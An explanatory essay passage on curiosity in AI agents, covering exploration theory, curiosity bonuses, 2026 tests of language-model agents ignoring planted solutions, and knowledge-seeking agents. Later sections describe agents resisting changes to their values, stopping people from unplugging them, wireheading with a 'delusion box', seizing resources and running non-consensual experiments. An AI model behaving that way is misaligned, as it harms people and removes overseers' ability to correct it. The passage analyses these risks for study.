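Even without such fears, AIXI can explore too little. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the agent eventually decides more exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to give up. This is sensible given what the agent believes, but it can leave much better options undiscovered. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling reduces the problem. A strong curiosity drive could also help an agent overcome a false fear, but it might lead the agent to ignore a justified one.

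### Copying skills and pooling experience

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that an AI may not need curiosity even while it is learning. Animals have one body and one lifetime and cannot copy what another animal has learned, so a kitten has to practise pouncing. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its new body within minutes. If it needed to learn more, it could use the raw experience of every other robot cat, or the huge amount of video of people trying things.

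On this view, curiosity develops only in agents that benefit from it. Their world must contain surprises they can use, and they must live long enough and remember enough for the knowledge to be worth the effort. The lever experiment fits this account, since exploration disappeared when the model had too little memory or when nothing it learned stayed useful.

Gwern also suggests that a large group of robots might explore best if none of them were curious. Each robot would seem closed-minded, because it would act on a single theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed. But each would have a different theory, and a shared network would then learn from all the results, so the group would explore efficiently. This is Thompson sampling spread across a population.

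Pooling experience works best when at least some of the group succeed, and copying doesn't help with a skill that no robot or person has yet learned. In the picture-clicking experiment by Xu and colleagues, random clicking gets past all seven pictures about once in 2,200 attempts. If 10,000 copies of a program made one attempt each, four or five would probably succeed, and the rest could learn from them. With 20 pictures, the chance would be about one in 3.5 billion, and all 10,000 would almost certainly fail.

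For problems like that, the group needs some way to direct its search towards what nobody has tried, but this doesn't have to be a motive in any one robot. Mhammedi and Cohan's search of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, needed a novelty signal but no curious agent. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that every agent needs a curiosity drive, but a weaker reason to doubt that the system as a whole has to track novelty.

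### Whether a training bonus leaves a drive behind

An AI trained with a curiosity bonus may end up without a curiosity drive, especially if the bonus stops affecting its choices before training ends.

Lidayan and colleagues showed the difference this makes with 100 levers, only one of which gave any points. One agent got a bonus based on how many different levers it had tried so far. It tried more levers than an agent with no bonus, then settled on the one that gave points. A second agent got a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls. It also found the right lever but kept switching away from it. This made sense given its rewards, because pulling a different lever once every ten pulls lost it an average of 1 point per pull and brought a bonus of more than 3.

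The first agent's bonus has the form

F = γφ(now) − φ(before),

where φ is the number of levers tried so far and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since φ can only rise and can't go above 100, it eventually stops changing. From then on, every pull gets the same bonus, which cannot make one lever better than another. Lidayan and colleagues proved that with any bonus of this kind, the policy that earns the most reward in total will eventually be almost as good as possible at the task itself. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another method with a similar aim, which did better on Montezuma's Revenge than the ordinary curiosity bonus it started from.

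Ordinary curiosity bonuses can distract an agent from its task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that one such bonus, random network distillation, helped agents in the game Montezuma's Revenge but made them much worse at the game James Bond. They instead trained one policy for points alone and another for points plus curiosity. When the curious policy scored fewer points than the other, the program gave points more weight. In both games, this method did as well as the better of the two ordinary approaches, training with the usual bonus or without one.

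The guarantees apply to the behaviour that earns the most reward in training. A network could behave that way and still have an interest in new things that shows up only in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though they doubt these would look exactly like human curiosity.

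A curiosity drive can also develop without a curiosity bonus in training. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, yet it produced curious animals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues model this as a search for the built-in rewards that lead to the most success across many environments. The comparison with AI is loose, because training usually adjusts an AI's behaviour directly instead of searching for rewards. Still, a developer can't rule out a curiosity drive by checking that the training code didn't contain a bonus for it.

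### Telling a drive from a calculation

An experimenter could look for a curiosity drive by measuring how many points an agent will give up for information. Suppose one agent only calculates, while another also values any new answer at 2 points. Both must choose between the safe option and the unknown one.

| Situation | Most the calculating agent would pay for the test | Most the curious agent would pay |
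|---|---|---|
| The unknown option pays 0 or 18 | 4 | 6 |
| The unknown option pays 0 or 9 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent already knows the answer | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the most informative, because only the curious agent gives something up to get an answer it can't use. The third row helps distinguish curiosity from habit, because an agent that learned in training to test everything might keep giving something up for answers it already has, while a curious agent would stop.

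A calculating agent might investigate something useless because similar investigations have been useful before. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to make it clear that the information had no later use, and repeat the test until the agent had time to learn this. A calculating agent should then stop giving anything up for the information, but a curious one should continue as long as the answers are new. The monkeys that preferred patterns leading to unfamiliar objects come close to passing this test, since they had plenty of practice and the new objects never brought them extra juice.

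### Would an AI keep its curiosity?

An AI that could rewrite its own code could also add or remove a curiosity drive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI without one would not add it, even if it knew how much people enjoy being curious. They compare the drive to a pill that makes someone feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get somewhere, and the pill wouldn't help with that. It might even hinder them if they kept opening the door without getting in.

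An AI that already has the drive is a harder case. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studied idealised agents that can change their own goals, and found that whether they do so depends on how they judge the future.

If an agent judges the future by its present goals and can foresee what a change to itself would do, it will keep pursuing those goals. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). If the agent doesn't realise that a change would affect its later actions, it has no reason to make or avoid the change, and it may damage itself by accident. If it judges the future by whatever goals it will have then, its best option is to give itself a goal that is always fully satisfied. A curious agent of this kind could satisfy its curiosity permanently without discovering anything.

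Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This seems to conflict with the first result, but both can be true, depending on what the AI values. Suppose a robot can find ten screwdrivers in a day without curiosity, or six screwdrivers and 20 interesting but useless facts with it. If the robot values only screwdrivers, it gains four a day by removing its curiosity. But if it values each fact as much as half a screwdriver, the curious day is worth 16 screwdrivers and the other 10, so it will keep the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they expect the drive to be replaced only in an AI that doesn't otherwise prefer to seek information in an emotional way.

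Exploration that designers add as a separate rule is easier to lose. Everitt and colleagues point out that random actions and Thompson sampling usually lower the result an agent expects, so an agent that judges changes by its present goals may modify itself to stop exploring. The agent that wrongly fears the test would expect to lose about 7 on average under a rule that forced it to test, so it would delete the rule and then have no way to discover its mistake.

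These results assume agents that reason perfectly about changes to themselves, which no real system does. But if the results hold even roughly for real systems, they create a problem for Byrnes's suggestion that designers could switch off curiosity once an AI is capable enough. By then the AI may value discoveries for their own sake, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing what it values.

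## How curious language models are

Language models seem to be a counterexample to the claim that curiosity transfers more easily than social drives. These programs, which power chatbots and many software agents, learn to predict text, mostly human writing. They can comfort someone after a bad day, apologise and give compliments, although nobody knows how to write a reward for caring about people. But in several tests from 2026, they showed little curiosity, even when exploring would have helped them.

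The transfer claim is about writing a reward signal that serves the same function as a human drive, and the models in these tests mostly had no such signal for curiosity. Their lack of curiosity is therefore weak evidence that curiosity is hard to build, but better evidence that it doesn't appear by itself once a system is capable enough.

### Imitation and character training

A language model learns by adjusting its network to make the next word in a text more probable. When a user writes that their dog has died, condolences are a likely continuation because people usually respond that way. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and often on people's ratings, which tend to be higher for answers that seem considerate. Neither step requires the model to want the user to feel better. A model can imitate kindness if it knows well what a kind person would write, whereas a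 social drive would give it a reason to act kindly even when kindness was neither a likely continuation nor likely to be rated highly. Kind words are therefore poor evidence that a language model has social drives, though it might have them.

A model can also learn to sound curious by imitation. Human writing is full of questions and delight in odd facts, so a model easily learns to call a question fascinating. This is no more evidence of a drive than a model's condolences are. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) warn that because chatbots sound human, people often credit them with human features they lack.

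Some developers also train for curiosity deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2024 that it wanted them to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. In its character training, the model writes several answers to a message, ranks them by how well they fit the traits, and is then trained to favour the higher-ranked ones. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave, also lists curiosity and warmth as intended traits. But ranking answers rewards whatever reads as curious, so it could teach a model to sound interested without teaching it to investigate.

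### Agents that ignore the answer

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow up on unexpected finds. Each agent was a language model that repeatedly sent a command to a computer, read the output and decided what to do next. The team took three standard sets of tasks and planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it.

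Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks such as processing files, and in SWE-Bench Verified the agent fixes real software bugs. For both, the team put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday chores in simulated apps, such as managing emails. The help page there listed a command with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

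Each agent made ten attempts at every task. In the table, the first figure is the share of attempts in which the agent saw the file or notice, and the second is the share in which it opened the file, ran it or called the command.

| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% / 37.1% | 78.6% / 49.9% | 79.7% / 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% / 17.4% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 93.9% / 14.8% |
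| AppWorld | 97.54% / 0.53% | 100% / 0.3% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The third model is a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the team had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b called the solution command about once in 190 attempts. Its success rate was 40.5% without the planted solutions and 43.1% with them. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solutions more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%. A more obvious file name didn't make agents use the solutions more often. On SWE-Bench, they used a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7% of attempts, compared with 8.4% for one called SOLUTION.sh.

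More reasoning made a large difference on some tasks. Users can set gpt-oss-120b to reason briefly or at length before it acts. In the Terminal-Bench attempts where the model saw the file, it used the file 18% of the time at the low setting, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any setting.

Adding a file-editing tool had the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench in two agent programs, first with only a command line and then with the editing tool as well. With the tool, the model's use of the planted solution fell from 16.0% of attempts to 8.4% in one program, and from 17.4% to 11.3% in the other. They suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, while an agent without one has to look around first.

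However, the agents with the editor also solved more of the ordinary tasks. This limits the team's conclusion that the settings that bring out the most curiosity also give the best results, though the conclusion holds for the prompts they compared. When they told gpt-oss-120b to explore and to investigate every file it found, its use of the planted solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 23% to 37%, and its success on the original tasks rose from 40% to 44.5%. Telling the model to be curious in general, as well as to explore, raised its use of the planted solutions by less than one percentage point.

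Engländer and colleagues also compared two ways of further training Command A Reasoning, one on AppWorld tasks and one on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained versions solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but called the solution command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained versions solved slightly more, 69% against about 66%. The team concludes that narrow training leaves a model with fewer approaches to try, though the difference at ten attempts is small.

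They then tried three ways of training agents to respond to the unexpected. In one, files disappeared and reappeared while the agent was working. None made agents use the planted solutions more often.

### Incuriosity or rule-following?

An agent may have good reasons to ignore a planted answer. A user who asks for a repair may want the agent to work it out itself, and a file that contains the whole solution could be a trap. Like a student who looks away from an answer key during an exam, an agent that ignores the file doesn't necessarily lack curiosity.

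To check this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning the agents wrote just after seeing a solution they never used. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and it found that agents preferred their own approach in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in more than 96% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it about half the time, but usually continued with its existing plan.

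A reminder also raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. The reminder, which appeared when the model first saw the file, was to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. A request to think should not have had this effect if the model had been following a rule against planted answers.

Models therefore seem unlikely to be following a rule deliberately, although their written reasoning is an incomplete record of why they act. Training that punishes shortcuts could make them habitually pass over such files without reasoning about them.

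The experiment also measures something more basic than a curiosity drive, namely whether agents connect what they see with what they are trying to do. They mostly failed to do this. The planted file was useful, so even an agent that searched only to complete its task should have opened it. To test for a curiosity drive, an experimenter would have to plant something strange but useless.

None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The effect of longer reasoning suggests that better models might notice more, but one comparison between model versions gave mixed results. GLM-4.7 used the solution more often than its predecessor, GLM-4.5, on Terminal-Bench (50% against 35%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% against 2.5%).

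### Choosing what to learn

The agents in those tests had a task from the start. Molinaro and colleagues looked at what language models do when they can choose their own goals. They had five models each play, 50 times, a text version of a game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. In each round, the player picks one of six potions to make, chooses ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe worked. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and knowing one recipe can help with another.

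After 12 practice rounds, players had 144 rounds in which they could pick any potion. They then took a surprise test on all six. Nobody had offered the human players extra money or course credit for learning the recipes, so those who practised several potions did so largely for their own reasons.

| Player | Success in free rounds | Success in surprise test | Picked the same potion again | Variety of choices |
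|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

Variety is the entropy of the player's choices, using natural logarithms. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

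GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and repeated it for the rest of the game, so it did very well in the free rounds and badly in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion, the first on its list, usually without finding the recipe. These two models varied their choices the least, although Claude's developer names curiosity as an intended trait. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, changed potions often but learned little, which shows that variety alone is not a sign of curiosity.

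Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe and made choices almost as varied as people's, so a language model can explore this way. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success in the free rounds to 99% but lowered its variety to 0.04, and asking it to act like a university student in a psychology study left its variety at 0.08. A later model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.30 for variety and 18% on the test when it played on a website that matched the human version.

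Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as exploiting a known solution to get positive feedback. That behaviour is also a reasonable response to the instructions, which explained how the game worked but not what counted as doing well. If the aim is to fill flasks, a player with one working recipe has no reason to look for another. A player motivated by learning progress would have moved on once it knew the recipe. GPT-5's choices are consistent with it having no such motive, at least in this game and with reasoning set to the minimum, as it was in the main experiment.

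### Five conditions for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues set four stricter conditions for calling an agent curious. These conditions apply to an agent that investigates a subject someone else has chosen, and each has a test that doesn't require looking inside the model.

| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result |
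| Its predictions improve because of what it observes | Check that its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't see the same observations |
| It chooses actions in order to improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value for the task, see whether it prefers the more informative one, and check that the preference disappears without the curiosity signal |
| It keeps the improvement | Clear its current text but not its stored memory, then clear both, and check that only the second removes the improvement |

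A fifth condition is that the agent decides for itself what to investigate. It applies only to open-ended curiosity, and Amayuelas and colleagues offer no behavioural test for it.

They conclude that current language-model agents explore at random instead of out of curiosity. An agent's network normally stays fixed while the agent works. Developers can make its output more random, have it try several lines of reasoning, or give it notes to consult, but these only change what goes into the network or how the program picks from its output. Consistent with this view, Engländer and colleagues found that making gpt-oss-120b's output more random barely changed how often it used the planted solutions.

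Stored memory alone does not meet the conditions either. The agent Voyager builds a library of code for skills it has learned, and the agent Reflexion keeps notes on its failures, but neither chooses actions to improve its predictions. Systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve can run long research projects, but people still supply the problem or the measure of success, so these systems do not meet the fifth condition.

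The verdict is strongest for systems whose design is public and easy to inspect. For others, Amayuelas and colleagues accept that the network might contain a hidden predictive model, so they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They also cite the planted solutions as evidence that agents do not measurably improve their predictions, but that experiment recorded what agents did with the solutions and did not require them to predict anything.

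The fourth condition is also open to doubt. A person who could no longer form lasting memories might still open every drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, and most people would call that curiosity.

### Learning from the text so far

The main objection to this conclusion is that language models do learn while they work. If a prompt includes several lines in an invented code with their translations, a model will often translate the next line better than it would without them, even though its network hasn't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. On this view, an agent that reads the results of its own actions improves its predictions through experience.

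Amayuelas and colleagues agree that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third, because nothing makes the agent choose actions to improve its predictions, and the fourth, because the improvement disappears once the observations no longer fit in the model's context.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether in-context learning could supply the missing motive. Measuring learning progress usually means retraining a world model again and again, which is slow. A model that learns in context updates its predictions as soon as it reads a new observation. The team therefore trained one network to predict what happens in a family of simulated worlds, froze it, and used its predictions to reward a second network that chose the actions. Their main reward for an observation is

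r = Σ [log₂ p(later result, with the observation) − log₂ p(later result, with the observation hidden)],

where the sum covers everything that happens afterwards. If an observation raises the probability that the model gives to each of three later results from 0.5 to 0.8, the reward is about 2 bits. A coin toss that doesn't help to predict anything later earns nothing.

They proved that no reward of this kind, built from a limited number of the model's predictions, can match information gain in every world. Such a reward can fail when the next event depends partly on chance and partly on the current situation. For example, a kitchen robot can predict its next view better once it sees that it is next to the fridge, and the reward counts this as progress even if the robot has learned nothing new about how kitchens work.

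This problem disappears when the result of an action does not depend on the current situation, as in a series of separate experiments. In such worlds, the reward approaches the true information gain as the series gets longer. The team tested it in three of them:

- The agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and a checkerboard of areas gave noisy readings.
- It tried to work out a secret colour code in the game Mastermind. In a noisy version, one colour in its guesses turned into a random one before it got feedback.
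- It learned how six potions transformed 108 kinds of stone, which allows 648 different experiments. In a noisy version, one kind of stone gave random results.

The team scored each agent by how well a model could predict the right answers from the agent's observations. With noise, agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents that acted at random, another case of the noisy-TV problem. Agents with the new reward did much better, and in the first test they matched agents trained directly on the final score. Without noise, rewarding surprise also worked well in the two games.

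The result partly answers the objection from Amayuelas and colleagues, since in-context learning can help train an agent that acts to learn. But someone had to add the reward and train the agent with it, and the predictors were small networks built for these worlds. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models often give badly calibrated probabilities, and that the limited context would restrict how long such an agent could keep learning.

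### Adding curiosity to language models

Several teams have added curiosity signals to language models directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, list intrinsic motivation among the ways to make models explore during training, along with random sampling and tree search. One example is the method in *CDE*, which trains models on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. Such training often makes a model settle too early on a few ways of answering. The method therefore adds a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable:

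B = −(1/T) Σ ln p(word),

where T is the number of words or word fragments in the answer and p is the probability the model gave to each. An answer made of three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 has a B of 0.92. If all three had a probability of 0.9, B would be 0.11.

A model could collect this bonus by writing nonsense, so the full reward limits it:

reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets its maximum size and ω is a weight that falls during training. With r = −1 for a wrong answer, κ = 3 and ω = 1, the bonus can't exceed a third of a point, so a wrong answer's total stays at −0.67 or below. Unusual correct answers get more reward than other correct ones. Wrong answers get less if the model was confident about them, which also helps to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy.

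The bonus raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, on four maths tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. When the bonus's weight stayed constant throughout training, the average did not improve. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. Amayuelas and colleagues would not call this curiosity, because the surprise comes from the model's own words.

Other systems respond to surprises in their environment. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built a phone assistant that describes the screen it expects after each tap and compares this with the screen that appears. When the differences for an app add up to more than a set threshold, the assistant looks up the app's documentation, code and past uses, and keeps a summary. The paper calls this curiosity, though it is instrumental information-seeking. The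 method raised the assistant's success rate on 116 phone tasks by an average of six percentage points across several models.

The system in *WorldLLM* (2025) comes closer to a curiosity drive. It keeps a set of theories, in ordinary language, about how a simulated world responds to actions. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, it chooses actions using intrinsic rewards alone and revises the theories as it observes the results. They say it meets their first four conditions without any change to the language model's network. Rewarding prediction error worked best, and rewarding learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. People still decided what kinds of theory the system could consider.

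*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to scientific data. The system generates a hypothesis, prompts a language model to rate how strongly it believes the hypothesis, tests the hypothesis on real data, and prompts the model again. The reward is the size of the change in belief, and a search program uses it to decide which hypotheses to develop further. A result that moves the model's belief from 20% to 90% yields about 1.65 bits by the earlier formula for information gain, while one that moves it from 80% to 90% yields about 0.05.

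On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, the system made 5% to 29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than competing methods did with the same budget. This comparison favours the system, because it was searching for results that surprise the model. Human judgments are better evidence, and experts in the relevant fields also found about two thirds of its discoveries surprising. But a fluke in the data can surprise both a model and an expert, so a system that seeks surprise needs a separate check on whether its discoveries are true.

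## What unchecked curiosity would do in a capable agent

In most experiments so far, curiosity was a bonus in a game or a small simulated world, where nothing the agent did could hurt anyone. If a capable AI acted in the real world and its curiosity outweighed its other goals, its behavior would depend heavily on which curiosity signal its designers chose.

### What each signal favours

An agent rewarded for novelty looks for states it has never been in. If every different observation counts as a new state, the agent can collect that reward by watching a counter on a screen. A 64-bit counter that goes up a billion times a second takes about 585 years to repeat a number, and the agent learns nothing from watching it. If the designers group observations into states more sensibly, the agent has to travel or build things to find new ones.

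An agent rewarded for surprise would settle on a source of noise, as in the noisy-TV problem. A capable agent could create its own source by building machines that generate random numbers. If its reward grows with the number of random bits it observes, it has a reason to build more of these machines and to stop people from unplugging them.

An agent rewarded for learning progress gains nothing from noise, but it can still earn reward from puzzles it makes for itself, such as computer-generated tunes that repeat every ten notes. Once it expects every tune to do this, more of them bring no progress, so it has to invent a harder kind of puzzle. It could keep finding harder puzzles in mathematics alone indefinitely. Such an agent might do brilliant work, but it would have no reason to choose problems that matter to anyone else.

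Information gain about the real world is the signal closest to scientific curiosity and the one most likely to lead to large experiments. Suppose an agent wants to know how often a drug causes a dangerous side effect. Its uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of patients tested, so testing four times as many patients halves the uncertainty, a gain of about 1 bit. The agent gains as much by going from 400 patients to 1,600 as it did by going from 100 to 400. A million patients would provide about 6.6 bits more than the first 100.

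A human researcher stops when learning more isn't worth the expense or the risk to patients. An agent driven only by curiosity would probably turn to easier questions first, but it would have no reason to rule out a larger trial. Its reward would also be the same whether or not the patients agreed to take part. Experiments that people have refused to do on ethical grounds could be especially rewarding, because nobody knows the results.

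Such experiments need laboratories, energy and computers. A curious agent would gather these resources to find things out, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment gathers resources for the control they give it. The effect on the people who owned the resources might be much the same.

### Bonuses that fade and worlds that don't run out

Most curiosity bonuses fade as the agent gets used to something, which might seem to limit how far it would go.

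| Reward | When it fades | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | When the agent returns to the same states | New states, including ones it creates |
| Surprise | When the world model learns to predict what happens | Any source of noise |
| Learning progress | When the agent masters something or stops improving | New things it can learn |
| Information gain | When the agent becomes sure how the world works | Questions it hasn't settled |
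| Empowerment | Familiarity doesn't reduce it | Keeping or gaining control |

A novelty bonus fades as an agent's surroundings become familiar, which pushes the agent to look elsewhere. The agent stops exploring only if there is nowhere new to go. The bonus can run out in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which has 24 rooms. A robot that has opened every drawer in one kitchen can still find novelty in the neighbour's kitchen.

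A curious agent runs out of things to learn in a small enough world. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter put an agent rewarded only for information gain in a grid of 10 by 10 squares. In one version, the agent knew everything except which square held a machine that dispensed rewards. All 100 squares were equally likely, so it had log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information to gain. Once it had found the machine, no action could teach it anything more, so it moved at random.

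In another version, the agent also had to learn the layout of the maze. It came across the machine early but ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from squares it had already visited. A task reward had no effect on the agent because its goal didn't include one.

If an agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about how the world works, it can't expect to gain more information than that, however long it lives. But this limit could be enormous for the real world. An agent that also wants to know particular facts, such as what is in a stranger's attic, would still have more to learn after it knew every law of physics. People also keep writing books, founding companies and falling out with each other, so there are always new facts to learn.

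### Agents that seek only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent whose only goal is knowledge. Orseau replaced the reward in AIXI, an idealised agent, with the aim of exploring its world completely, so the agent needs no teacher to provide rewards.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define such an agent for worlds without chance. It begins with every possible world, gives each a probability, and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. After a history h of actions and observations, ρ(h) is the total initial probability of the worlds that are still possible. The agent's utility is

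u(h) = −ρ(h),

and it counts this only at one time in the distant future. It therefore tries to have ruled out as much as possible by then, and will accept long periods of learning nothing if they lead to a better experiment.

Suppose four worlds are equally likely and the agent can open one of three doors. The room behind the first door looks the same in all four worlds, so opening it leaves ρ at 1. The room behind the second looks one way in two worlds and another way in the other two, so opening it would reduce ρ to 0.5. The room behind the third looks different in each world, so opening it would reduce ρ to 0.25. The agent opens the third door because that reduces ρ the most.

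This definition brings back the noisy-TV problem in a world with chance, because every coin toss makes the agent's history less probable. *AIXIjs* describes a test with a source of noise beside the starting square. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise, while an agent rewarded for information gain ignored it. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), this difference matters only in worlds with chance, and in other worlds both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible by their own standards.

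The later version of the agent therefore uses information gain. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn.

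So curiosity can make an agent careful, but only about losing its own chances to learn. An experiment that kills a patient is not a trap for the agent, because it can still learn afterwards. These results also describe an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and an agent with a rougher model of the world may not recognise a trap until it is in one.

### Why a knowledge-seeker would not deceive itself

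A capable agent can usually find ways to interfere with its own inputs. For example, a robot meant to keep a room tidy could put a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. Ring and Orseau represented this with a "delusion box", a program the agent writes, which can change each observation before the agent receives it. They asked what four idealised agents would do with one.

| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
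|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible worlds | Doesn't use it constantly |

The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the program and already knows its output. Suppose the possible worlds with a delusion box have a total initial probability of 1 in 1,000, and the true world has a probability of 1 in a million. Finding the box reduces ρ to 0.001. Watching its output can't reduce ρ further, because the output looks the same in every world with a box. If the agent looks at the real world instead, it can keep ruling out worlds until ρ reaches 0.000001.

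Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than proofs, and the one about the knowledge-seeker assumes an agent that already acts as well as possible in a world without chance. Because their agent seeks improbable observations, it might well connect a real source of noise to its sensors if it could. Rewarding information gain instead should prevent that.

A more practical difficulty is that the argument concerns an agent that calculates its utility from everything it has observed and has no way to change that calculation. In a real system, the curiosity bonus is a number in a computer's memory, and an AI that came to value the number itself could raise it. The argument therefore supports the narrower claim that an agent that values knowledge, rather than the number, has no reason to feed itself false observations.

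Ring and Orseau then let the environment change or delete the agent's own program. The reinforcement learner now behaves like an agent that cares only about survival, because it can give itself full reward as long as its program stays intact. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, and the danger makes it somewhat more timid, but it has to keep finding things out as well as survive.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI, since it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. That is an advantage, but it doesn't make the agent safe. An agent that can't satisfy itself with illusions will keep acting on the real world, and by their account it is interested in every part of that world, which includes people.

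### When an agent has to try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. This assumption holds in Atari games, where an agent that falls into a pit starts again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it.

Their theorem is about agents that explore enough to be "asymptotically optimal". Let V*(h) be the most reward an agent could expect from now on, given its history h, and let V(h) be what it can expect from its actual behaviour. The agent is asymptotically optimal if

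V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as time passes,

with probability 1, in every environment a computer could simulate. This asks less than it may seem to, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing could get it out.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action leads to almost the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. They proved that, under both conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about.

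If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. An agent that can no longer find any way to harm itself has probably lost most of its abilities, because almost anything useful in the real world can also be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and point out that even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves.

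To see why the theorem holds, imagine an agent that has pressed a button five times with no benefit. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, the sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that is certain to become optimal in every world has to become optimal in that one too, so it must eventually press the button again. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and to sequences of actions as well as single ones.

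If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 presses and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the presses continue. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

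Three well-known designs, including Thompson sampling and Inq, explore this much even in worlds where the No Heaven assumption is false. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq as an agent whose inquisitiveness distracts it from maximising reward. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to set out on it.

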